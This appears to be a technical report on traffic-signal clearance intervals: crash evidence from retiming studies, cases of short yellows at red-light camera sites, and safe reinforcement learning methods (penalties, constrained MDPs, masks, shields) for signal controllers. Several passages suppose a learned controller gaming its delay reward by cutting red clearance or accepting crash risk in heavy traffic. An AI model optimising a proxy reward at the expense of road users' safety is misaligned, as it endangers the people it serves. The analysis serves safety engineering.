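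Bonneson and colleagues quote an estimate that red-light running directly causes at least 16 to 20 per cent of collisions at signals, so halving violations should not halve total crashes. If the crashes caused by red-light running fell by the same 36 to 50 per cent as violations, the total would fall by roughly 6 to 10 per cent. FHWA's figures for violations and crashes are compatible, but the crash figures need separate evidence.

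### The study behind the crash figures

McGee and colleagues attribute their crash estimates to "better designed before-after studies" without naming the studies there. Two of the numbers can be traced to *Changes in Crash Risk Following Re-Timing of Traffic Signal Change Intervals* (Retting, Chapline and Williams, 2002), which found 8 per cent fewer crashes and 12 per cent fewer injury crashes. Retting also co-wrote NCHRP Report 731. The 14 per cent at the top of FHWA's range has no named source in the draft.

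The 2002 study has the strongest design in this field. The researchers randomly assigned 122 intersections to be retimed or left alone. NCHRP's *A Guide for Reducing Collisions at Signalized Intersections* places these intersections in two New York counties. Of 51 eligible intersections in the first group, 40 needed different yellow or red clearance times to match ITE's proposed practice. The researchers then compared crashes in the two groups over the next three years.

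| Type of crash | Change relative to control sites | P value |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | −8% | 0.08 |
| Injury crashes | −12% | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian and bicycle crashes | −37% | 0.03 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the retiming had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the fall in injury crashes is statistically significant but the fall in all crashes is not, although FHWA presents both without qualification.

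FHWA also credits these results to yellow time alone. The intersections in the study received the combination of yellow and red clearance times that ITE's proposal called for, so how much each contributed to the benefit is unknown. This matters for a signal controller that might be allowed to change only one of them.

It is also unclear which kinds of crash the retiming prevented. Longer clearance intervals should reduce angle crashes most directly. In the study, these fell by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 21 percentage points, according to CMF Clearinghouse's *Modify change plus clearance interval to ITE 1985 Proposed Recommended Practice*, an entry in a database of crash research. The true effect could be anything from a 45 per cent fall to a 37 per cent rise. Rear-end crashes with injuries rose by 8 per cent, with the same large standard error, according to CMF Clearinghouse. The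 clearest effect is on pedestrians and cyclists, who may benefit because more cars have left the intersection before they set off.

### Regression to the mean

Random assignment matters here because cities normally retime the intersections with the worst recent crash records. Suppose a city has 100 intersections that each average five crashes a year. By chance alone, about 13 of them will have eight or more crashes in any given year, and those 13 will average about nine. If the city retimes them, they will average about five crashes the following year, a fall of 44 per cent, even if the new timing has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost any treatment of crash hotspots look more effective than it is.

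Comparison sites remove the problem only if they had equally bad luck beforehand. The usual remedy is a method called empirical Bayes, which estimates how many crashes a site should have had by mixing its own record with the record of similar sites:

expected crashes = w × (prediction from similar sites) + (1 − w) × (crashes at this site)

The weight is w = 1/(1 + k × prediction), where k measures how much apparently similar sites differ from one another. If the prediction from similar sites is five crashes and k is 0.2, then w is one half, and a site that had nine crashes has an expected count of seven. Only a count below seven afterwards would suggest an improvement.

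Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) used this method at 31 intersections in Maryland and California where agencies had lengthened yellow, red clearance or both. NCHRP's *Compilation of CMFs* gives their results as crash modification factors, which divide the crashes that happened by the crashes expected without the change. As percentages, they come to:

| What the agency lengthened | Sites | Average increase | All crashes | Rear-end | Angle |
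|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow only | 5 | 1.0 s | +14% | −7% | +8% |
| Red clearance only | 14 | 1.1 s | −20%* | −20% | −3% |
| Both | 11 | 0.8 s yellow, 1.0 s red | −1% | +12% | −4% |
| Total still below ITE's value | 12 | 0.9 s | −27%* | −15% | −16% |
| Total above ITE's value | 15 | 1.6 s | −8% | −36%* | +7% |

Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The last two rows group the sites by the total length of the yellow and red times instead of by which of the two was lengthened.

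The 14 per cent rise after longer yellows is weak evidence against FHWA's claim because it comes from only five intersections. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of 49 per cent, so it is compatible with both the 8 per cent reduction in the 2002 study and serious harm. CMF Clearinghouse's *Increase yellow change interval* nevertheless gives this result 90 quality points, against 50 or 60 for the entries from the randomised 2002 study. The database labels the 2002 study a simple before-and-after comparison, which seems inconsistent with its random assignment.

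Crashes fell by 27 per cent, and injury and fatal crashes by 34 per cent, at sites where the lengthened interval was still below the value ITE recommended. At sites where agencies exceeded that value, crashes fell by 8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the kinematic equation, since the first added second should help most where the interval is shortest. Each group had about a dozen sites, so NCHRP advises caution.

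### Cities that retimed their signals

The Champaign-Urbana study is the longest of the follow-ups and one of the least encouraging. Local governments there adopted a common timing policy in 2010 and 2011 that used ITE's equation for through traffic and capped yellow at 5 seconds and red clearance at 2.5 seconds. CUUATS compared crashes at 25 of the retimed intersections in the five years before 2011 and the five years starting in 2011, without comparison sites.

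Crashes fell from 507 to 452, or 11 per cent. A test on the yearly totals gave a P value of 0.41, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the drop was in Urbana, where crashes fell by 22 per cent, against 3 per cent in Champaign. Crashes without injuries fell from 399 to 321, but crashes with injuries rose from 108 to 131, and pedestrian crashes rose from 9 to 15. In New York, by contrast, injuries and pedestrian crashes improved most. Without comparison sites, it is impossible to tell whether the timing contributed to these changes.

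The yearly counts in Champaign-Urbana show how the choice of years can make such a study misleading. The 25 intersections had 128 crashes in 2008, 66 in 2010, when the retiming began, 101 in 2011, and 79 in 2014. Crashes rose 53 per cent from 2010 to 2011 but fell 38 per cent from 2008 to 2014. CUUATS suggests that regression to the mean may explain the low figure for 2010, and it used five-year periods to avoid relying on one unusual year.

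Even with five years of data from 25 intersections, the Champaign-Urbana study had too few crashes to confirm or refute the 8 per cent fall. If crashes varied only by chance, researchers would need about 1,250 in each period before a fall of that size was two standard errors from no change, but the study had about 500.

Albuquerque, New Mexico, switched off its red-light cameras in December 2010. On 1 January 2011, it lengthened the yellow at 18 former camera intersections and the red clearance time at two others. Guerin compared the first 11 months of 2010 with the same months of 2011, using 37 other intersections as a comparison group. Most of the retimed intersections had working cameras for most of the earlier period, so the effects of the new timing are hard to separate from those of removing the cameras.

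The loss of the cameras could have hidden some of the benefit of a longer yellow. Or drivers who had learned to be careful around cameras may have stayed careful for a while, in which case an effect of the cameras would be mistaken for an effect of the yellow. Guerin acknowledges that he couldn't separate the two, and that his methods did not correct for regression to the mean. CUUATS reports that he found a significant fall in crashes with only property damage. One chapter of its report also lists a significant fall in angle crashes among his findings, and another lists one in rear-end crashes.

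Violations fell sharply in Denton, but its crash count is very weak evidence of how the longer yellow affected crashes. The intersection had seven crashes in 2018, compared with five in each of the two previous years. Three of the seven happened before the city lengthened the yellow on 11 April, and the four in the rest of the year amount to an annual rate of 5.5, almost the same as before. An intersection that averages five crashes a year will also have seven or more in about one year out of four by chance. Violations gave a clear result within a month, which illustrates why researchers like to count them.

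### Adding red clearance

The crash evidence on red clearance time is no clearer, although this case should be simpler because red clearance comes after the yellow and doesn't affect whether the last car entered legally. McGee and colleagues consider the strongest study to be that of Souleyrette and colleagues, who analysed 11 years of crashes at four-way intersections in Minneapolis. Crashes fell for about a year after the city introduced red clearance times, but the reduction didn't last. Roper and colleagues also found no long-term benefit.

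According to Guerin, however, Datta and colleagues found that red clearance times of 1.5 to 2 seconds reduced right-angle crashes and injuries in Detroit. Srinivasan and colleagues found the 20 per cent fall in crashes shown above, but angle crashes barely changed, even though red clearance is meant to prevent them. Most of the studies that McGee and colleagues reviewed had weak designs or no controls, and the reviewers call the effect of introducing red clearance unclear.

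A benefit could fade because drivers notice the delay before the cross street moves and begin to rely on it. McGee and colleagues found little sign of this, since longer red clearance times generally did not increase red-light running. Phoenix is a partial exception. In the second phase of that experiment, violations rose significantly at some sites after the city lengthened red clearance times for left turns. Wu and colleagues advised the city to keep its existing values. They also warned that their sensors had trouble identifying violations where left turns switch between protected and permitted, so part of the increase may be measurement error.

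### Reading the results backwards

These numbers can be used to estimate the harm from shorter clearance intervals only if shortening the intervals reverses the effects of lengthening them. In that case, the 36 to 50 per cent reduction in violations would become an increase by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and the 8 per cent fall in crashes would become a rise of about 9 per cent.

Phoenix directly tested whether shortening the yellow increases violations. At the alternating sites, engineers switched between the old, shorter yellow and the longer one every two weeks, and violations were significantly higher with the shorter yellow. But they did not shorten the yellow below the city's standard values. Two weeks may also be too short for drivers to adapt to either setting, so the difference might not be the same after a year.

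Shortening a yellow might at first do more harm than an equal increase does good. One reason is that drivers used to the old yellow would keep entering as late as before, and some would now run the red. When a yellow gets longer, the same habits leave drivers with time to spare. The harm from a shorter yellow might shrink as drivers learned the new timing, unless a program kept changing it.

The original length of the interval matters too. Agencies tended to lengthen intervals that were too short by ITE's standard, often at intersections with bad safety records, whereas a program could shorten intervals anywhere. If the pattern in Srinivasan's results is real, trimming an interval well above ITE's value might add few crashes, but the same cut at an intersection already below it could add many. A single average such as 8 per cent hides that difference. It is also not evidence about cuts larger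 than the second or so that agencies typically added.

A large federal study may fill part of the gap. FHWA's *Transportation Pooled Fund Program Quarterly Progress Report* describes collecting crash records from Utah corridors with short and long yellows, and work on crash data from Oregon. The agency planned a final report for autumn 2025. It released the crash data that September and revised them in March 2026. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study Intersection Summary* (2025) lists sites in Utah, Oregon and Florida. In December 2025, ITE (2025) was still waiting for the study before issuing its planned update.

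A comparison of corridors would include yellows that are still short, while a study of lengthened yellows cannot observe short ones after the change. But agencies usually give faster roads longer yellows, and crashes on those roads tend to be more severe. Unless analysts separate the effect of the yellow from the effect of speed, corridors with long yellows could look more dangerous than those with short ones.

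## Reported cases of short or shortened yellow lights

Agencies have also shortened yellow lights, or kept them at the legal minimum, outside any experiment. Most known cases involve red-light cameras, which photograph vehicles entering on red so that a city can fine their owners. Fined drivers have a reason to time the yellow, and several cases were discovered because they did. Short yellows at lights without cameras are more likely to go unnoticed, so the known cases can't show how common the practice is.

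Many of the people who write about these cases have a stake in them. In 2001, the office of Dick Armey, then majority leader of the US House of Representatives and an opponent of red-light cameras, published a report arguing that changes in engineering guidance had shortened yellows and so created the violations that drivers were fined for. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group that campaigns against cameras, promotes an article titled "6 Cities That Were Caught Shortening Yellow Lights For Profit". Camera companies and the cities that collect the fines have an interest in denying such claims. Official audits are a better guide. The California State Auditor, for instance, reviewed seven local governments with cameras and found that they generally kept to the required yellow times and that only two had made significant revenue.

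### Florida's change to the speed rule

Florida's legislature authorised red-light cameras across the state in 2010, when engineers had to calculate the length of a yellow light from the speed limit or the 85th-percentile speed, "whichever is greater". The Florida Department of Transportation deleted those three words from its manual in 2011. The Florida House of Representatives' bill *CS/HB 149* (2011) would have written the same phrase into law. The Tampa Bay television station WTSP reported the deletion in May 2013, in an investigation that Forno (2013) copied to a mailing list as *FL shortens yellow light times, camera operators rejoice*.

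On a road with a 45 mph limit and an 85th-percentile speed of 52 mph, the change lowers the minimum yellow from 4.8 to 4.3 seconds. Agencies could keep the longer yellow, but some did not. In February 2012, state engineers told Pasco County to cut yellows on U.S. 19 from 4.5 seconds to the new minimum of 4.3. The kinematic equation gives 4.3 seconds for 45 mph, so if that was the limit, the yellow was still long enough for drivers who obeyed it. For a driver going 52 mph, the cut widened the dilemma zone from about 25 feet to about 40.

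WTSP found that the reductions around Tampa Bay were typically at intersections or along corridors with cameras. The new minimum also lengthened some yellows that had been too short for years. Mark Wilson, a traffic operations engineer at the department, said it had only been cleaning up its manual to match federal guidelines and had no financial motive, since none of the fine money went to it directly. Wilson thought the engineer responsible for the instruction to Pasco County, who had since retired, had mistaken a minimum for a required value. WTSP replied that the old wording already complied with the federal guidelines.

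The state took $83 of each $158 fine, most of it for general spending, and the local government kept $75. OPPAGA's *Florida Red Light Camera Programs* (2014), a memorandum from the legislature's research office, reports that total revenue rose from $37.6 million in the 2010–11 fiscal year to $118.9 million two years later. Cities were adding cameras during this period, so the shorter yellows may explain little of the growth. WTSP's own estimate was that the shorter yellows cost drivers millions of dollars a year.

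A spokesman for American Traffic Solutions, one of the largest camera operators, rejected the idea that a short yellow could trap innocent drivers, arguing that no red-light runner is innocent. He also said that some drivers would adapt to longer yellows. The field studies suggest that this adaptation is only partial.

Within weeks of the broadcast, Florida lengthened its minimum yellows by 0.4 seconds by raising the reaction time in its formula from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds. At 45 mph, the minimum became 4.7 seconds, almost what the deleted rule would have required for traffic at 52 mph. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Florida to Increase Time Duration of Yellow Lights* (2013) reports deadlines of the end of 2013 for camera sites and June 2015 for all other signals. Wilson hoped that rear-end crashes would fall as fewer drivers braked hard.

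Florida legislators also considered changing the incentives. A bill described in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2014) would have banned camera tickets wherever signal timing did not meet the state's specifications. It would also have moved the $70 of each fine that goes to the state's general revenue into a fund for making intersections safer.

### Florida's crash figures

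OPPAGA compared crashes at 230 camera intersections on state roads in the two to three years before and after each camera started.

| Crashes | Before cameras | After cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4,032 | 5,454 | +35% |
| Angle | 1,560 | 1,909 | +22% |
| Sideswipe | 987 | 154 | −84% |
| All types | 9,849 | 11,035 | +12% |
| With injuries | 5,091 | 5,023 | −1% |
| With deaths | 37 | 19 | −49% |

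OPPAGA did not attribute the extra crashes to shortened yellows, though some news coverage did. It measured the change in crashes from the date each camera started, not from any change in the yellow. The last of these cameras started in August 2011, half a year before the instruction to Pasco County. The location of the increases also does not fit that explanation. Miami-Dade and Broward counties accounted for 95 per cent of the rise in rear-end crashes, while the shortened yellows that WTSP reported were around Tampa Bay. At the sampled sites in Hillsborough, Pasco and Pinellas counties, which surround the bay, rear-end crashes fell by 83 overall.

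The figures are weak evidence even about cameras. OPPAGA had no comparison sites, and it cites another state agency's finding that crashes at all of Florida's signals rose by 21 per cent from 2011 to 2012. The 84 per cent fall in sideswipes is large enough to suggest that police may have started to classify crashes differently, which would inflate the other categories. The National Coalition for Safer Roads (2014), a group that supports cameras, highlighted the fall in deaths in a press release, but that number comes from the same uncontrolled comparison. OPPAGA declined to draw a firm conclusion about safety.

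### Chicago's three-second yellow

Chicago uses a 3-second yellow where the speed limit is 30 mph or lower and a 4-second yellow on faster streets. The city's *Red Light Camera Enforcement* page says that the 3-second yellow is decades old, that the city changed no timings when it installed cameras, and that 3 seconds is adequate for anyone driving at or below the limit. By the kinematic equation, however, a driver at 30 mph needs 3.2 seconds, slightly more than the city provides.

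WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* (2022) examined an intersection where a driver had received a $100 ticket. The streets are about 60 feet wide, with a 30 mph limit. Adding 7 mph to the limit to approximate actual speeds gives a yellow of 3.7 seconds, but the signal's yellow lasted 3 seconds. The red clearance time, however, alternated between 1 and 2 seconds, while McGee and colleagues' formula gives 0.47 seconds. Davey Warren, an engineer who had spent most of his career at FHWA, told WBEZ that the timing was "probably OK" for safety but that the city was "entrapping drivers into running red lights".

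The arithmetic supports him. A driver doing 37 mph who is just too close to stop comfortably reaches the intersection 3.7 seconds after the yellow begins and needs about 1.5 seconds to clear it. Under the recommended timing, the driver enters legally and is still inside for the first second of the cross street's green. Under Chicago's timing with a 1-second red clearance, the driver runs the red by 0.7 seconds and is inside for the first 1.2 seconds of that green. With a 2-second red clearance, the overlap is only 0.2 seconds, so the city can fine a driver who is in less danger than one who entered legally under the recommended timing.

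*Chicago Red Light Camera Enforcement* (Mahmassani, Schofer and colleagues, 2017), a study commissioned by the city, found a similar pattern in six years of data from 152 cameras. Violations were less common where yellows were longer and more common where red clearance times were longer. These differences between sites could have other causes, but they are some evidence against the city's argument that a longer yellow would not stop people from running the red.

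### The 77,000 tickets

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) reports that Chicago began issuing tickets in 2014 that it would previously have rejected. At the city's request, Redflex, which had run the cameras, rejected any violation with a recorded yellow below 3.0 seconds. When Xerox took over in February 2014, the city told it to accept 2.9 seconds. Officials cited an industry standard that lets signal equipment deviate from its setting by a tenth of a second. They added that Xerox's system cut off further decimals, so a recorded 2.9 could mean 2.999.

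The city's transportation department put the number of tickets with a 2.9-second yellow at about 77,000, worth $7.7 million in fines, according to *City Watchdog Slams Management of Red-Light Camera Program* (Brockway, 2014). The city had changed which recordings it would accept. The lights had not changed, although some headlines gave that impression, including one in the ABA Journal that attributed the tickets to shortened yellows. The old policy would have excused all 77,000 tickets, while an extra tenth of a second of yellow would have saved only the drivers who entered in the first tenth of a second of red.

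The inspector general was mainly investigating sudden jumps in tickets at 12 intersections, and found no evidence that the city had altered yellows to cause them. The investigators also did not find that anyone had manipulated the cameras to raise violations, but they couldn't rule it out because Xerox had erased computers that held some of the maintenance records. They also saw the operation of a conflict monitor, which in Chicago switches the signals to flashing red if a yellow falls below 2.7 seconds. This limit catches a faulty timer but permits a yellow one second shorter than the recommended 3.7 seconds.

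Some of the city's administrative judges dismissed tickets with yellows under 3.0 seconds, and the city stopped processing such tickets in September 2014. The inspector general told the council in *Inspector General's Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety* (2014) that the city had permanently restored the old cut-off by late October. Drivers got no general refund. In February 2018, an Illinois appellate court ruled for the city in *Kata v. Chicago*. According to *Illinois Appellate Court Again Sides With Short Yellow Times*, published by TheNewspaper, a site hostile to cameras, the court noted that a yellow set to 3.0 seconds could last from 2.89 to 3.12 seconds. The judges called it "mere speculation" that any particular yellow had been too short.

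Since the lights stayed the same, there is no reason to expect that the new cut-off changed crashes much. Chicago's best crash evidence concerns the cameras. Mahmassani and colleagues compared 340 camera sites with 236 others and corrected for regression to the mean. Angle and turning crashes fell by 19 per cent, rear-end crashes rose by 14 per cent, and the total fell by 10 per cent. According to Chicagoist (2014), the *Chicago Tribune* suggested that cameras and short yellows together could be raising the risk of rear-end crashes. This is plausible because a driver who fears a fine may brake harder when the yellow is short. Testing it would require comparing camera sites that have short yellows with those that have long ones.

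### Refunds in smaller cities

Some cities have repaid drivers who were ticketed at lights with short yellows. In Paradise Valley, Arizona, a red-light camera was working properly, but the yellow for a left turn lasted 3 seconds instead of the typical 4.5. Nearly 1,200 people received tickets there in May and June of one year. Phoenix New Times' *Red-Light Camera Problem in Paradise Valley Caught Quickly, Says Judge* reports that the town learned of the problem when a ticketed driver sent in a video. The town refunded the fines and its share of the fees for driving classes.

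The evidence from Chattanooga, Tennessee, an often-cited case, is thin. Opponents of cameras say the city had to refund $8,800 because of an illegally short yellow. MTAS's *Traffic-control Lights*, a guide for Tennessee's local officials, explains that state law sets a minimum of three seconds and makes cities responsible for meeting it. The refund alone doesn't establish that anyone had shortened the yellow, and it isn't evidence about crashes. Two larger lawsuits, which could have forced Chattanooga and neighbouring Red Bank to repay millions, failed in 2010. Security Magazine's *Traffic Cameras Are Lawful, Says Judge* (2010) reports that the judge upheld the cities' authority to regulate traffic with cameras.

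*Safety Benefits of Yellow Timing Increase Documented in Denver* (The Truth About Cars, 2009) describes the most dangerous timing reported here, a 3.0-second yellow at a Denver camera site with a 45 mph limit. This combination leaves a dilemma zone of 86 feet. The city raised the yellow to 5.0 seconds after a newspaper exposed the short timing. Redflex had earlier recorded 125 violations in 12 hours at this site and two others, while their yellows were still 3.0 seconds. Choosing camera sites by such counts will favour intersections where the yellow is too short, which need engineering changes more than cameras. In Florida, 56 per cent of the local governments that answered OPPAGA's survey had tried no engineering remedy before installing cameras.

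None of these cases includes crash counts from before and after a yellow light was shortened. They document more tickets, or tickets that the city should not have issued.

### Fines as a competing objective

A longer yellow could turn a Florida city's camera surplus into a loss. Local governments there typically pay the camera company between $4,250 and $4,750 per camera per month. At $75 a fine, a camera needs about 57 to 63 paid fines a month to cover its fee. With a $4,500 fee and 100 paid fines a month, the city would have a monthly surplus of $3,000. If a longer yellow halved the number of fines, as it halved violations in several field studies, the city would lose $750 a month. OPPAGA found that 16 per cent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had already had trouble paying. WTSP reports that after a 2009 Georgia law required longer yellows, violations in many towns fell by 80 to 90 per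 cent and camera programs almost disappeared.

Han, Cherry and Yang (2013) at the University of Tennessee reviewed earlier research on this conflict, and their university summarised the review in *Professors study dilemmas in sustaining red light camera programs*. They considered four changes that could affect camera revenue. Shortening the yellow and raising the speed limit each increased both red-light running and the chance of a crash. Shorter signal cycles increased red-light running. Loading a signal closer to its capacity, for example with an unnecessary turn signal, caused congestion but did not increase violations or crashes.

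Ten years after Han and colleagues reported their finding on crashes, Cesme and colleagues found no study of how shortening a yellow affects safety. The earlier finding therefore probably rests on indirect evidence, either comparisons between sites or studies of lengthened yellows. Han and colleagues thought that engineers have room for judgement within design standards, and that some combination of measures might raise enough money without causing delays. They did not conclude that cities should simply give up the revenue. Cherry said the difficulty is measurement, since fines are tangible while the value of safety is "not easily captured".

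Han and colleagues found that shortening the yellow, lengthening the red clearance time or doing both had no effect on the efficiency of traffic flow. That makes sense if the time taken from the yellow is added to the red clearance, roughly as in Chicago, because the green stays the same length. A city that wanted more fines could make this trade without causing delays that drivers would complain about. This trade would not increase a throughput reward, but shortening both intervals would. An agent trained on that reward would therefore also remove the red clearance time that made Chicago's short yellow tolerable.

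No audit or court ruling in these cases established that anyone shortened a yellow to raise money. But yellow times can drift towards the minimum without any such plan if officials track the ticket revenue from shorter yellows but not the crashes. Florida could report camera revenue to the dollar, while its local governments did not uniformly collect crash data for camera intersections. Each month, Chicago's transportation department reviewed the ten cameras with the most tickets and the ten with the fewest, and concentrated on those producing few or none. In a 2013 audit, the city's inspector general could not confirm that Chicago had chosen camera sites by their crash records. Shortening a yellow by a few tenths of a second can raise ticket totals within weeks, but even where crashes are counted, any increase could take years to distinguish from chance.

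## What penalties, constraints and shields can guarantee

Much like the officials in Florida and Chicago, a program that learns to time a signal gets frequent feedback about delay, at every step, but almost never about crashes. Penalties, constraints, masks and shields differ mainly in how much they rely on feedback about crashes. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), who helped develop shields, warn in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a program trained with penalties may still choose unsafe actions after training.

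### Penalties and rare crashes

The simplest method replaces the reward r at each step with

r − λc

where c is 1 if something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. If the reward counts vehicle-seconds of delay saved, the weight λ is the number of vehicle-seconds the designer would give up to prevent one such event.

Suppose switching the signal early saves 5 vehicle-seconds but causes a crash once in a million times. If the penalty for a crash is λ, the average penalty per early switch is λ/1,000,000, so switching early increases the expected reward unless λ exceeds 5 million vehicle-seconds. That is about 1,400 vehicle-hours, or $28,000 if an hour is worth $20. Most people would probably put a higher price on a serious crash, so a designer could easily defend a λ large enough to make switching early reduce the expected reward.

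But the program learns about the penalty only from crashes that happen in training. If it switches early 100,000 times, the chance of seeing no crash at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

So in about nine training runs out of ten, c is always zero and the penalty has no effect, however large λ is. In the rest, at least one crash occurs, which makes the switch look at least ten times as dangerous as it is. The program would need about 25 million early switches to estimate the average penalty with a standard error of one vehicle-second. At four phase changes per 90-second cycle, the 5,000 simulated hours that Kwesiga and colleagues used would contain only about 800,000 phase changes of all kinds.

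Designers can instead penalise a more common event, such as a traffic conflict, which is a near miss measured by how close in time or space two road users came to colliding. If one early switch in a thousand leads to a conflict, 100,000 switches will produce about a hundred, and any weight above 5,000 vehicle-seconds per conflict will deter the switch. The conflict count is then a second proxy objective, and reducing it prevents crashes only if conflicts predict them.

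Even with an accurately estimated penalty, the program will accept danger if doing so reduces delay enough. With λ at 10 million, the early switch carries an average penalty of 10 vehicle-seconds. The program will reject the switch when it saves 5 vehicle-seconds but accept it when a longer queue raises the saving to 20. It will therefore take more risks in heavy traffic.

Very large penalties can also make learning harder. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a simulated robot to visit coloured squares in order while avoiding walls and bombs. With large penalties for unsafe moves, the robot never reached the reward it earned under the other training methods. In another test, a simulated car penalised for hitting walls was still hitting them when training ended.

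### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates danger from the reward and puts a limit on it. In the standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, the program looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

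E is the average over all the ways traffic might develop, γ is the discount factor, and d is the limit on the expected cost. The designer chooses d, which is easier to interpret than λ.

Many algorithms turn this back into a problem with a single score by using a Lagrange multiplier, again written λ:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises the penalised reward r − λc. The method is therefore a penalty with a weight that adjusts during training:

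λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

The step size α controls how quickly λ changes. Suppose the limit is 0.01 conflicts per cycle, λ is 2,000 vehicle-seconds and α is 10,000. If the latest batch of training averages 0.03 conflicts per cycle and the next averages 0.005, λ rises by 200 and then falls by 50. Under certain mathematical conditions, this process leads to the best policy that respects the limit.

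That policy can still cause conflicts every day. A 90-second cycle repeats 960 times a day, so a limit of 0.01 conflicts per cycle allows nearly ten a day, or about 3,500 a year. If all of a day's conflicts fell within three rush hours, the rate in those hours would be 0.08 per cycle, eight times the limit, but the daily average would still comply. The conflicts could also all involve pedestrians on one crossing, unless the designer sets a separate limit for that crossing.

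The best policy may even take dangerous actions at random, up to the limit the constraint allows. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that mixing actions can bring the average exactly to a limit that no single action matches. For example, suppose the limit is 0.01 conflicts per cycle, a cautious plan causes 0.002, and a faster one causes 0.034. A controller that picks the faster plan a quarter of the time averages exactly 0.01.

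The way costs add up also matters. With γ at 0.99, a conflict 500 decisions ahead carries less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, which makes little sense for a signal that runs all year. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list two alternatives. One limits the average cost per step. The other requires the total cost to stay within a bound b with at least a given probability η:

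P(Σ cₜ ≤ b) ≥ η

A city could use this second form to require no more than ten conflicts on 95 per cent of days. That would rule out a policy with many bad days but still permit individual conflicts.

In theory, the designer could rule out every violation by setting d to zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it never occurs. But Gu and colleagues warn that such a strict limit can ruin the reward. The rare-event problem also prevents training from confirming that the average is exactly zero. If c records crashes, most batches contain none, so C appears to be zero and the update leaves λ unchanged. If the limit is slightly above zero, the same batches put C below it, and the update lowers λ until the penalty disappears, even if the true average is above the limit.

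The update also responds only after violations have happened. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods often work well in experiments but cannot provably guarantee safety at any time. A stricter requirement, that the cost stay within its limit at every step, is hard to learn. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce it with a mechanism outside the learning program.

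### Action masks

An action mask gives a definite guarantee because it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero. The probabilities of the remaining actions are scaled up so that they again add up to one:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s)

where a is an allowed action and the sum covers all allowed actions b. If a policy would choose three phases with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the mask forbids the first, the other two get 60 and 40 per cent. The forbidden phase never appears, even if the program is untrained or the reward strongly favours it. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a mask easy to add.

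A simple mask checks only whether an action is allowed now, so it can let the program reach a state where it can't avoid breaking a rule. Suppose no pedestrian may wait more than 90 seconds after pressing the button, and someone on the side street has waited 70. Starting a main-street green breaks no rule at that moment. But if the green has to last at least 24 seconds and is followed by 5 seconds of clearance, the pedestrian will wait at least 99 seconds, so the mask should have forbidden the green.

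Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds, a constraint much like a minimum green. To prevent an overflow, the controller has to keep the valve shut whenever the level is above 93 litres. This limit, which the rules don't state, comes from a look-ahead calculation based on the capacity, flow and holding time. Shield designers use this kind of calculation.

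### Building a shield from a safety automaton

Designers first express the safety rule as a safety automaton, a list of states with the moves allowed between them. For two crossing streets with a 4-second yellow and a 2-second red clearance, the automaton could read the signal display once a second:

| Last display | Allowed in the next second |
|---|---|
| Main green | Main green or main yellow |
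| Main yellow, seconds 1 to 3 | Main yellow |
| Main yellow, second 4 | All red |
| All red after main, second 1 | All red |
| All red after main, second 2 | All red or side green |

The same rows apply to the side street with the names swapped. Any other display, including green for both streets, leads to an error state with no exit. Each street needs one state for green, four for yellow and two for red, so the automaton has 14 safe states and one error state. A 4.3-second yellow and a 1.5-second red clearance would need steps of a tenth of a second and 118 safe states, which is still small for a computer.

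Engineers can also write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The first row of the table becomes

G(main green → X(main green ∨ main yellow))

where G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or". Software can translate formulas like this into an automaton.

The next step is to treat safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The environment chooses what happens on the road, the controller chooses the display, and the controller loses if the automaton ever reaches the error state. An algorithm marks the error state, then works backwards, repeatedly marking every state from which the environment can force a move to a marked state, until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region W, where the controller can stay safe indefinitely.

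Write g for the current state of the game, l for the latest observation and δ for the function that gives the next state. The safe actions are then

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Alshiekh and colleagues use this set in two ways. They can give the learning program the set before it chooses an action, which amounts to an action mask with the look-ahead built in. Or the program can choose any action a, and a shield then passes a on if δ(g, l, a) is in W and otherwise substitutes a safe action a′.

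In both versions, the shield provably prevents any sequence of actions from breaking the rule, as long as the environment behaves as the model assumes. This guarantee doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, the reward or the amount of training, so it applies from the first second of training. The shield also provably blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn it into a violation.

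### A shield that inserts a missing all-red

Shields were first applied to hardware, and one of the original examples was a traffic light. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, imagined a controller for a highway and a farm road, so complicated by sensors, push buttons and optimisation that nobody could verify it in full. They wanted to enforce three rules:

1. The two roads never have green together.
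2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without an all-red step between.

A shield for the first two rules needs no memory and only three logic gates, because each display is either allowed or forbidden on its own. The third rule depends on the previous display. Its automaton has three safe states: green for the highway, green for the farm road, and red for both.

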